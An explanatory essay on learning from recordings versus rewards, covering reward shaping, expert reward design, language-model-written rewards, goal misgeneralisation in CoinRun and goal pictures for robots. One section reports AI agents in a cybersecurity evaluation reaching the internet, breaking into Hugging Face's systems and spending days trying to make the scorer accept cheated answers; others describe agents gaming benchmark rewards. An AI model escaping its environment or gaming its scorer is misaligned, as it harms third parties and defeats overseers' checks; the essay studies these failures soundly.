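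Suppose a driver leaves the brake pedal as it was in 98 of every 100 video frames. A policy that always repeats the last action matches the driver in 98% of frames, but if the car sets off without braking, the policy will never brake. More recordings of the same kind would not reveal this mistake, because the policy would match them just as often.

De Haan and colleagues produced the problem on purpose in Pong by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the screen. The imitator that saw this number was better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, and worse at playing. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of imitation in a realistic driving game, where one network saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

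| | Saw the recent path | Did not see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information had the better score on recordings and about twice as many collisions.

De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, treating each subset as a guess about what the expert was responding to. In Pong, the program represented each image as 30 numbers, which gives about a billion subsets. The program then played a limited number of episodes using different subsets and received only the total score for each episode. In two simpler control tasks, after tens of episodes it performed almost as well as an imitator that had never received the misleading input. In Pong, it also matched such an imitator.

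A few dozen outcome scores were enough to pick out the right policy among those the network had already learned from recordings, though they would have been too few to teach a network to play Pong from scratch.

Other remedies don't need scores. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies misleading inputs by changing the system's starting state, and applies the method to cart-pole and a simulated reaching task. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings, but it assumes that the misleading input is the previous action. The first remedy relies on an intervention and the second on prior knowledge, as the theory of passive learning would suggest.

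### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data

Imitation needs recorded actions, which most video lacks. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of actions. They hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict a compressed description of what was missing. Because it didn't have to predict every pixel, it could ignore details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

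The researchers then froze this model and trained a second network on top of it, using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. The recordings included both failures and successes, without labels to distinguish them. The second network learned to use the current view and a movement of the arm to predict the description of the next view.

To use the model, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The program looks for the sequence of movements that minimises

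E = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖

where z describes the current view, s is the position of the arm, P is the predicted description after the movements a₁ to a_T, and z_goal describes the picture. It samples many sequences, keeps the ones whose predicted result is closest to the picture, and samples again around those. The arm makes the first movement of the best sequence, and the program plans again from the new view.

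Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories, without training it on data or rewards from either. In three reaching tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its target. The system could also pick up objects and move them.

But people gave the program a lot of help. For picking up and placing an object, they gave it three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and then in place. The program worked towards the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, so a person had already broken the task into stages. Each movement could cover at most about 13 centimetres. The researchers also ran only ten trials per handling task, and a robot that succeeds half the time in the long run could easily succeed in anything from two to eight of them.

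V-JEPA 2 learned from at least 16,000 times as much video as robot data. The video could teach it how objects look and move, but not which command moves this arm to the left, because the video contained no commands. It learned the effects of commands entirely from the 62 hours of robot data. The model never controlled anything during training, so it is a good example of learning from other people's interventions. The distance to the goal picture then serves much like a reward for ranking possible plans, although training used no reward.

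### Robots that practise

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that, unlike V-JEPA 2, improves by trying. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of one task. After that, the robot attempted the task itself. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake.

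The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The value of a state is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still to go. Suppose the robot is 100 steps from finishing a shirt. If it is 80 steps away after the next 10, it has done better than expected:

advantage = −10 + (−80) − (−100) = +10

If it is still 95 steps away, the advantage is −5. The program marks actions as positive when their advantage is above a threshold for the task, and always marks human corrections as positive. The policy then trains on all the data, good and bad, with this mark as an extra input. While the robot is working, the program sets the mark to positive so that the policy produces the better kind of action.

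| Task | Practice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varied laundry and espresso | Own attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each of 600 own attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, after a dip in the first round |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 own attempts | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
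| Folding a T-shirt with its collar up | Two rounds of 600 own attempts | 97% success |

Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it also rises when the robot works faster. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10% gives only an eighth more successes per attempt, so if throughput doubles, most of the gain must come from speed. The operators' corrections could hardly account for that speed because, as Amin and colleagues note, they interrupt the robot and are better at fixing large mistakes than at making it faster.

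The biggest gains came from combining outcome labels with corrections, so they don't show what the labels did alone. The two shirt-folding tests are more informative because nobody corrected the robot during them. The new information was the robot's own attempts and people's verdicts on them. Copying those attempts without the verdicts would mostly have reproduced what the robot already did, including misplacing the collar.

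The labels alone were not enough, though. For the T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same data with two other learning methods, and neither method improved much on the policy trained only by imitation.

The robot also needed to start with a reasonable policy learned by imitation, because it explored mainly through small random variations in its behaviour. In the T-shirts and shorts task, imitation alone had brought the success rate close to its maximum. People still had to judge every attempt and put the objects back for the next one.

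### Learning from the wrong click

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has completed a task on a website. A form may appear to go through even though the agent filled in a box wrongly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* whether language agents could learn from what their actions lead to when nobody scores the result.

Training started from recordings of an expert. At each step, the agent proposed other actions, and the program carried them out and recorded the results. For example, an invalid date might produce an error message, and a wrong click might open the wrong page. In one version, the agent trained to predict these results before it trained to copy the expert. In the other, it used the results of each action to explain in writing why the expert's was better, then trained on those explanations.

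Both versions beat imitation in all eight environments, for three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In three of the environments, the researchers then added reinforcement learning. These are success rates for a simulated shop (WebShop) and a household simulated in text (ALFWorld), with "early experience" standing for the version that predicts results:

| Training | WebShop, Llama 8B | WebShop, Qwen 7B | ALFWorld, Llama 8B |
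| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 47.3% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| Early experience | 58.6% | 56.2% | 85.9% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0.8% | 64.8% | 83.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 84.4% | 93.8% |
| Early experience, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

Seeing the results of its own actions raised the Llama model's success in the shop by 11 points, and reward then raised it by another 33. The two gains are not quite comparable, because reinforcement learning also gave the agent more training. But in every column, reward added more than early experience did, and agents with early experience still did better than those without it after both groups had received rewards.

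The results for reinforcement learning alone depend heavily on the model. The algorithm, GRPO, has the agent try each task several times and reinforces the attempts that earned more reward than the others. If all the attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce. Before any training, the Llama model completed none of the shopping tasks. Qwen completed 0.8% of them, which was apparently enough for GRPO to work, and its final score was well above its score from imitation. The two models differ in other ways too, so their starting success rates may not explain the difference in results.

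Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agent needed to see the results of actions. In one test, the Llama model wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what any alternative led to, then trained on them. Its success in the shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. In another, it trained to prefer the expert's actions over its own, again without seeing the results, and reached at most 53.1% before the training collapsed. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from observing consequences.

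The researchers call the method reward-free, and the agent did train without a reward, but judgements about outcomes still shaped the data. For a customer service task, a program generated several attempts and kept only those that earned the full reward. For a search task, it kept only attempts that ended in a correct answer. The agent's explanations also started from the assumption that the expert was right. Even the predicted results included outcome feedback, since an error message is a distinct sign of failure. The agent was trained only to predict such messages, but it then copied an expert who avoided them.

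### When a random reward raises the score

These agents' scores rose so much once they received rewards that the rewards seem to have taught them a lot, though research on mathematics shows that such a rise can have other causes. Language models often practise mathematics with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) first showed that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can improve substantially even if the rewards are random or wrong.

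*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three rewards of this kind:

- a coin toss, which gives 1 half the time whatever the answer is
- an inverted reward, which gives 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones
- a reward for matching a wrong answer that the model itself gives often.

Even when a coin toss decides the reward, and so gives no information about mathematics, training can raise a model's score by making its answers more consistent. Suppose there are ten questions. On seven of them, the model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. It gets 5.1 questions right on average. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets 7 right. If there were three questions of the first kind and seven of the second, the same change would lower its score from 3.9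 to 3, so this kind of training helps a model that was mostly right to begin with.

GRPO could have such an effect because it limits how far an update can change the probability of each word. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 1, so the limit only blocks downward changes. Random changes in both directions would then tend to favour words that were already likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes training with random rewards and such a limit as mainly changing how varied the model's answers are, while making little use of the reward. The paper also warns that a model can become consistent and still settle on poor solutions.

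Another explanation is that the models memorized the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable gains to contamination, which means that a model's training text already contained the test problems. Random rewards might then bring out the memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also identifies layers of the network that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. But its tests treat a question as contaminated whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This would include any question that the model had learned to solve, which weakens the evidence.

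Contamination may also be only part of the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that none of its training datasets appear among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes direct overlap less likely, though the list may be incomplete.

A model that scores higher after training with rewards may not have learned anything from them. Similarly, the gel's Pong rallies got longer although nothing distinguished hits from misses. The obvious control is to run the same training with random rewards. For the robots, researchers could shuffle the success and failure labels among the attempts and train again. Shuffled labels would not favor attempts with the collar facing up, so if the robot still reached close to 97%, it could not have learned this from the labels.

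### How much should come from recordings?

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) are prominent advocates of learning from experience. Zhang and colleagues adopt their idea that an era of learning from human data will be followed by an "era of experience", in which agents learn from rewards from their environment. They cite AlphaGo, which became better than any human at the board game Go, as an example of what reward can do.

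The argument for learning from experience has two main parts. First, recordings take human effort and cover a narrow range of situations, whereas an agent that acts can produce new data for as long as it runs. Second, an agent that only copies an expert cannot discover that something else works better. Physical Intelligence's robots provide evidence for both points, since they became faster and more reliable by practising as well as learning from demonstrations.

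Go is unusually well suited to learning from outcomes, however, because a program can play millions of games and the rules determine who won. Robots have no such rules for judging success, and many websites don't report whether the agent did what the user wanted. The original AlphaGo also began by copying human games, although a later version learned without them.

One argument for relying mainly on recordings is that these agents needed little practice. The robot that learned to keep the collar up had tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then made 1,200 attempts of at most 200 seconds each, or at most 67 hours in total. De Haan and colleagues needed only tens of scored episodes to correct a policy on simple tasks. The Llama model made no progress in the shop with reward alone. Reward alone did work for Qwen, but that model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text,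 so none of these agents learned from outcomes alone.

Filling gaps in the recorded data might prevent compounding errors in kart racing. The racing kart fell off the track because nobody had recorded a recovery, and a large enough collection might include one for every situation. This is less likely to work for a long task, because the recoveries a learner needs depend on the mistakes it makes, and nobody knows those before it has acted. A larger collection also wouldn't show whether the brake light causes braking unless somebody had interfered with the light.

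So the agent's own actions seem to matter most for finding its mistakes, and outcome labels for correcting those mistakes without an expert or for outperforming one. The experiments rarely separate these two benefits. A test could train two copies of a robot policy on equal numbers of labelled attempts, one on its own attempts and the other on those of a differently trained robot. If both improved equally, the improvement would come from the labels, and it would hardly matter whose attempts they described.

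## Designing rewards, and how they go wrong

A signal of success or failure after each attempt is useful to an agent that succeeds at least occasionally. But if a task takes 20 steps and only one of four possible actions is right at each step, an agent that acts at random has a (1/4)²⁰ chance of completing it, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At a thousand attempts a second, the first success would take about 35 years on average. Until then every reward is zero, and an agent whose value estimates all start at zero has nothing to learn from.

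Most tasks are easier than this because more than one sequence of movements will work. There are many ways to fold a shirt, for example. If two of the four actions were acceptable at every step, choosing actions at random would succeed about once in a million attempts. At 200 seconds each, a million attempts would still take a robot more than six years.

Engineers call a reward sparse if it is zero almost all the time. Curiosity and recorded demonstrations can help an agent learn when rewards are sparse. So can reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for making progress.

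### Paying for progress

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

A small example shows why. The agent starts two steps from the goal. The first step takes it to a junction, where it can either step to the goal, which is worth 3 and ends the ride, or turn back to the start. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. With γ = 0.9, riding straight there earns

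1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6

while going round and round earns the bonus on every second step:

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

So the agent does better if it never arrives.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to pay for progress without this side effect. The designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

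F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the example is minus the number of steps left, it is −2 at the start, −1 at the junction and 0 at the goal. The step to the junction now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and turning back earns −0.8. The final step earns 1 on top of the 3 for arriving.

| Reward | Ride to the goal | Circle forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival only | 2.7 | 0 |
| Arrival, plus 1 for each step closer | 4.6 | 5.26 |
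| Arrival, plus the change in potential | 4.7 | 2.0 |

The potential adds exactly 2 to both returns, so riding to the goal stays ahead by 2.7. This works for any route. Over a ride of T steps, every potential along the way is added once and subtracted once with the same weight, leaving only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term shrinks to zero if the ride never ends, and it is zero if the ride ends at the goal, because the goal's potential is zero. Either way the agent gets −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where it started.

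Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other bonus for transitions can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the conditions for this guarantee. The basic theorem assumes a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the chances of what comes next, and a potential that stays fixed during training. The potential must also be bounded for rides that never end. If rides can end, the usual rule is to set the potential to zero at every end state. If the designer does this for the goal but forgets a ditch, also two steps away, and leaves its potential at 5, falling into the ditch adds 0.9² × 5 =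 4.05 to the return, more than the 2.7 that reaching the goal is worth. Klassen adds that without discounting (γ = 1), every policy must eventually reach an end state.

Whether shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which in the example is 2.7 at the start and 3 at the junction. Both correct steps then earn exactly 0 and turning back earns −0.57, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use a rough estimate such as the distance to the goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this kind of shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial value estimates.

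The guarantee holds only when the designer adds the bonus to the true task reward. Bahrpeyma points out that a reward that replaces the task reward, such as one learned by a network or written by a language model, has no such guarantee without a separate proof.

### How experts write rewards

Reward designers mostly work by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight publications whose authors described their design process. These authors wrote a weighted sum of terms, then adjusted the weights or the terms until the car drove acceptably.

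Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards. They call the participants experts, though most were doctoral students and seven were undergraduates. The task used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and scored a point for each one on which it wasn't hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

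Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, so they assigned these states 1 and −1. They assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. In the smaller of the two grids, the food could be nine steps away, and the agent would become thirsty on the way 61% of the time, after which every step it remained hungry earned it −1. At the water, it could collect 0.3 on most steps without that risk.

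This is the same problem as the circling bicycle. The participant had ranked the states sensibly but hadn't considered that the agent would add up the rewards. Most of the others thought the same way. About 83% rated how good each state was, while only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain score.

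A reward can also suit one learner and not another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for this task, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8, and ranked the rewards by the true score each time. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so two rewards picked at random kept their order only slightly more than half the time. With one reward, agents scored at least four times as high at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99.

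They report that 68% of the participants they could assess had fitted their reward too closely to their choice of algorithm or settings. But a participant counted if any reward they had tried and dropped did much better than their final one under any of three standard algorithms, so there were several ways to be counted. The large experiment is stronger evidence that a reward that trains one agent well may describe the task poorly.

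In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and gravel, and the robot then meets ice. The reward doesn't cover ice, so it gives no evidence of whether the designer would object to the robot crossing it. A robot that maximises the written reward may drive straight across, but one that considers both possibilities and plans cautiously will go round.

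### Learning the reward from people

Designers can avoid writing a formula by asking people to compare behaviour. A person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one, and a network learns to give each clip a score r that predicts these choices. A common rule is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If clip A scores 2 more than clip B, the network predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The agent then trains on the network's score. This method is useful for behaviour that people can recognise but can't define, such as a graceful walk.

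The reward network has learned only from the clips that people judged, and an agent in training may find behaviour unlike anything in them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney (2023) studied what happens when a new agent trains on a reward that has already been learned. A reward that worked for the first agent can fail for the new one, and in simple grid and movement tasks the severity of these failures could depend on the design of the reward network and the mix of behaviour in its data. McKinney therefore argues for testing learned rewards by training new agents on them. An agent that performs well at the end of its own training is weak evidence that the reward is right, since the agent may never have reached the situations where the reward is wrong.

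### Letting a language model write it

Language models can take over the trial and error of designing rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and had it write 16 rewards as short programs. The system trained an agent on each reward, measured how well the agent did the actual task, and kept the reward that gave the best result. GPT-4 then received that reward with a summary of how each of its terms and the agent's score on the actual task had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. A run had five rounds and each task had five runs, so the search could train 400 agents per task.

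GPT-4's rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' human designers on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because the detailed results count 24 tasks (83%) on which GPT-4's rewards matched or beat the human ones. Other researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work with the human rewards, which gave the human designers an advantage.

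The system used the true score to choose between rewards, and GPT-4 used it to guide its revisions, but the agents never trained on it. On the 20 tasks that used a pair of robot hands, the score was either success or failure, a sparse signal that is hard to learn from directly. It was still enough to choose among 16 candidate rewards, because GPT-4 had already narrowed the search to plausible ones.

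Later systems changed the search. CARD tests each new reward on stored attempts and discards it if it doesn't rank successes above failures. RDA replaces the true score with a model that rates from images how much of the task the agent has completed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compares six such systems with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best overall, and the others were hard to tell apart.

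The same researchers tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped. All four were simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model or keeping the version of each agent that had earned the most of its own reward. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the weights of terms it already had. The first round matters a lot, though. In one run of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the best of eight first attempts produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

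Two of the researchers then watched clips of the trained agents and rated whether each had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. On two tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 agents earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of them flailed. To check that this wasn't a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In another task, a robot arm that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

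The study had only two raters, both involved in the research, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, though hopping backwards is clearly not walking. The more useful finding is that ratings of success followed the benchmark closely on tasks such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78) but only loosely for the patient-care robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26), where success depends on things like force and speed that a viewer can't easily see. A model that judges from images would probably have the same trouble.

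Systems of this kind optimize whatever their score measures, so if the score leaves something out, a better search widens the gap between the score and the intention. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to learn from and rewards that match what the designer wants. The walking benchmark's reward is dense and easy to earn without walking. A reward of 1 for a walk that a panel of people judged normal would match the intention much better, but an untrained humanoid might never earn it.

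### The coin at the end of the level

The bicycle and the humanoids earned high rewards for behaviour nobody wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the remedy is to change the reward. But an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

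In the new setting, these agents kept their skills but used them to pursue a goal the designer hadn't intended. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at staying alive, since it didn't go after the coin and kept going past it.

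Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so more training on those levels couldn't have taught the agent to tell the two goals apart. It learned the one that was easier to learn. As in the earlier example of the paddle with a hole in it, researchers couldn't tell from a rising score which goal the agent had.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of those levels, it misses it in only 0.9% of all levels (2% × 45%). Over a long training run, even that small loss seems to have been enough to favour going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere.

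Variety doesn't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to reach cheese in a maze, first keeping the cheese in the top right corner and then spreading it over a growing area around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't established whether the goal was the colour or the shape, and it would be hard to call either choice a mistake if the designer hadn't thought about it.

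An agent may not have a single goal. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic were trained on the same reward, but the actor, which chooses the moves, learned to go right, while the critic, which estimates the value of each state, learned to value a location.

A designer can often tell the two failures apart by checking the reward at the moment the agent misbehaves. The bicycle agent was receiving plenty of reward while it rode in circles, so the designer has to rewrite the reward. The agent that ran past the coin received none, so the mistake would have shown up in the reward during training if the levels had included situations where it could occur.

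### When the agent works on the scorer

This test is harder to apply when an agent tries to influence its own score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a general way to cheat within hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheated answers.

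The incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't establish that training on rewards taught the agents to do this. But it shows why a scorer that can be fooled is harder to deal with than the coin. Suppose a training program rewards an agent whenever a scorer accepts its answer. When the agent solves a task honestly, the goals "solve the task" and "get the scorer to accept" lead to the same reward, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. Moving the coin lowers the reward of an agent that runs right, but new tasks won't penalize an agent for aiming at acceptance, because the program rewards every accepted answer. On tasks too hard to solve, an agent that finds a working cheat will even get more reward than an honest one. The designer has to improve the scorer or find evidence of success that doesn't depend on it.

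### Scoring each step

One obvious improvement is process feedback, which scores each step as the agent goes instead of only the final answer. A pass-or-fail result carries little information. If an agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average, by the entropy formula used earlier for the cultures, and a failure doesn't show which step went wrong. In the 20-step task at the beginning of this section, an agent that found out after every step whether it was right, and started again after each mistake, would need only 31 attempts on average.

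Someone has to supply those marks, and the wrong kind recreates the problem with the bicycle. If a program gives a language model one point for every correct line of a proof, the model scores 10 points for a complete 10-line proof but 50 for 50 true but useless lines.

A safer mark is the change in the estimated chance of success. Say the estimate starts at 20%, rises to 50% after the first line and drops to 40% after the second, and then the third line completes a proof that passes the final check. The marks are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6. A pointless line doesn't change the estimate, so it gets a mark of zero. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so the marks always add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Physical Intelligence's robots similarly learned from how much each movement reduced the estimated time to finish.

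Adding up the marks also limits what an agent can gain by fooling the estimator. If a confident but false line raises the estimate from 40% to 90%, the agent earns 0.5, but when the proof fails the final check, the last mark is −0.9. The total for the whole attempt is −0.2, the same as for any other failed attempt. If the designer rewards the agent using the marks but leaves out the final check, the agent keeps the 0.5 and so benefits from writing convincing nonsense.

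So guidance can be detailed without being easy to exploit, provided that the final check is sound. But marks of this kind also preserve any fault in the check. The arm that pressed too hard on the patient would have kept doing so, because the marks would only have measured progress towards a score that left out pain. To make the arm gentler, the designer has to penalise force directly. The penalty deliberately changes which policy is best, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. For example, if scratching the itch earns 1 and each of 15 steps of contact subtracts 0.1, the best policy is never to touch the patient.

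## Can goals be trained without reward?

Problems like these are a reason to consider leaving reward out, and at least one writer has pointed to DishBrain as a case of learning without it, in a dispute about the free energy principle. Steven Byrnes argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle applies to every living thing by definition, so it can't explain how a particular brain works. He found every concrete claim he had seen about the brain's algorithms easier to discuss without it. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov offered DishBrain's Pong cultures as an example that he thought would be hard to understand without active inference.

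### Who told the culture to play Pong?

In the comments under his reply, Leventov accepted that the neurons might be doing a form of reinforcement learning instead. But he thought this should also count as reward-free, "because nobody told the culture to play Pong".

Nobody did, in words or numbers. But the experimenters fixed the goal when they chose which event would bring noise.

One commenter doubted that the cultures had learned much. From the paper's plots, the commenter estimated that an average rally lasted about one hit and that the paddle covered almost half the screen. A paddle that ignored the ball would do about as well, because with an even chance of hitting each ball it would average 0.5/0.5 = 1 hit before a miss. A rise to 1.2 hits would mean hitting 55% of balls instead of 50%. That gain does look small, but it could still be real, since the empty chips and resting cultures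 showed no significant gain. Leventov couldn't settle the matter because he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract.

He also claimed that for a uniform culture, there is no explanation between simulating every connection and applying a general theory such as active inference. But Kagan and colleagues had already suggested one, a simpler mechanism in which noise disrupts the connections that led to a miss. This mechanism doesn't require beliefs or preferences.

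Byrnes and Leventov also disagreed about an imaginary lizard that moves to warm spots when it feels cold and to cool spots when it feels hot. Byrnes supposes that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm with a reward for getting closer to a comfortable temperature. A supporter of active inference could instead say that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks this adds only confusion. Leventov prefers the active inference description because it is more general and simply defines a goal as a belief about the future. The choice hardly matters to someone building a lizard, because something has to set the comfortable temperature either way. If it is set to 10°C instead of 30°C, the lizard will keep itself too cold.

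Byrnes also argues that predicting and acting need different learning algorithms, an objection with more bearing on training. His reason is that a learner can observe what it should have predicted after a prediction fails, but not what it should have done after an action fails. Leventov replies that perception and action depend on each other too closely to consider separately. A learner with a good world model can partly make up for the missing information by calculating what other actions would have led to, but it still needs a goal. The proposals below supply that goal in different ways.

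### A picture of the finished job

The most direct proposal is to show a capable agent the result it should produce. There is good evidence that this works for simple tasks. One simulated agent learned to put a lid on a box from a single observation of the finished task, and V-JEPA 2 moved a real robot arm to match pictures of the desired result.

Reward isn't logically necessary for giving an agent goals. A commenter on Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* pointed out that a designer who could write an agent's motivation perfectly as code could remove the reinforcement learning and give that code directly to the planner.

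A picture rarely describes exactly what a person wants. Suppose a person gives a household robot a photograph of a clean kitchen, and the robot picks the plan whose predicted camera view has the smallest distance from the photograph. Washing the dishes would leave a few cups in slightly different places, giving a distance of 3. Pushing the dirty dishes into a cupboard would leave the counter almost exactly as it is in the photograph, giving a distance of 1. Holding a print of the photograph in front of the camera would give a distance of 0, so the robot would prefer this plan to the other two.

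The robot has no reward to hack, but it can still satisfy the measurement without doing the job. The photograph also includes details the person doesn't care about, such as the afternoon light, and leaves out things they do care about, such as whether the gas is off. Pictures of the intermediate stages would rule out some shortcuts, but they wouldn't show anything outside the frame.

The existing experiments provide little evidence about this risk. V-JEPA 2 could move its arm only a short way at a time, and it had no obvious way to produce a misleading camera image. A better planner would have more such shortcuts to choose from.

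### Preferences copied from people

In active inference, the agent's preferences serve the same purpose as a reward function, so a designer who writes them by hand can make the same mistakes as one who writes a reward function. Jeff Beck, commenting on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, suggested taking the preferences from people's behaviour instead.

In the first stage of his proposal, researchers choose an area where people's decisions are acceptable but not ideal. They record how often people take each action and how often each outcome follows, then train an agent to reproduce both. In the second stage, they train another agent to bring about slightly better outcomes while taking each kind of action as often as people do. If that works, they can shift the outcomes a little further and repeat. The limit on actions is meant to prevent drastic solutions, such as ending hunger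 by killing everyone who might be hungry.

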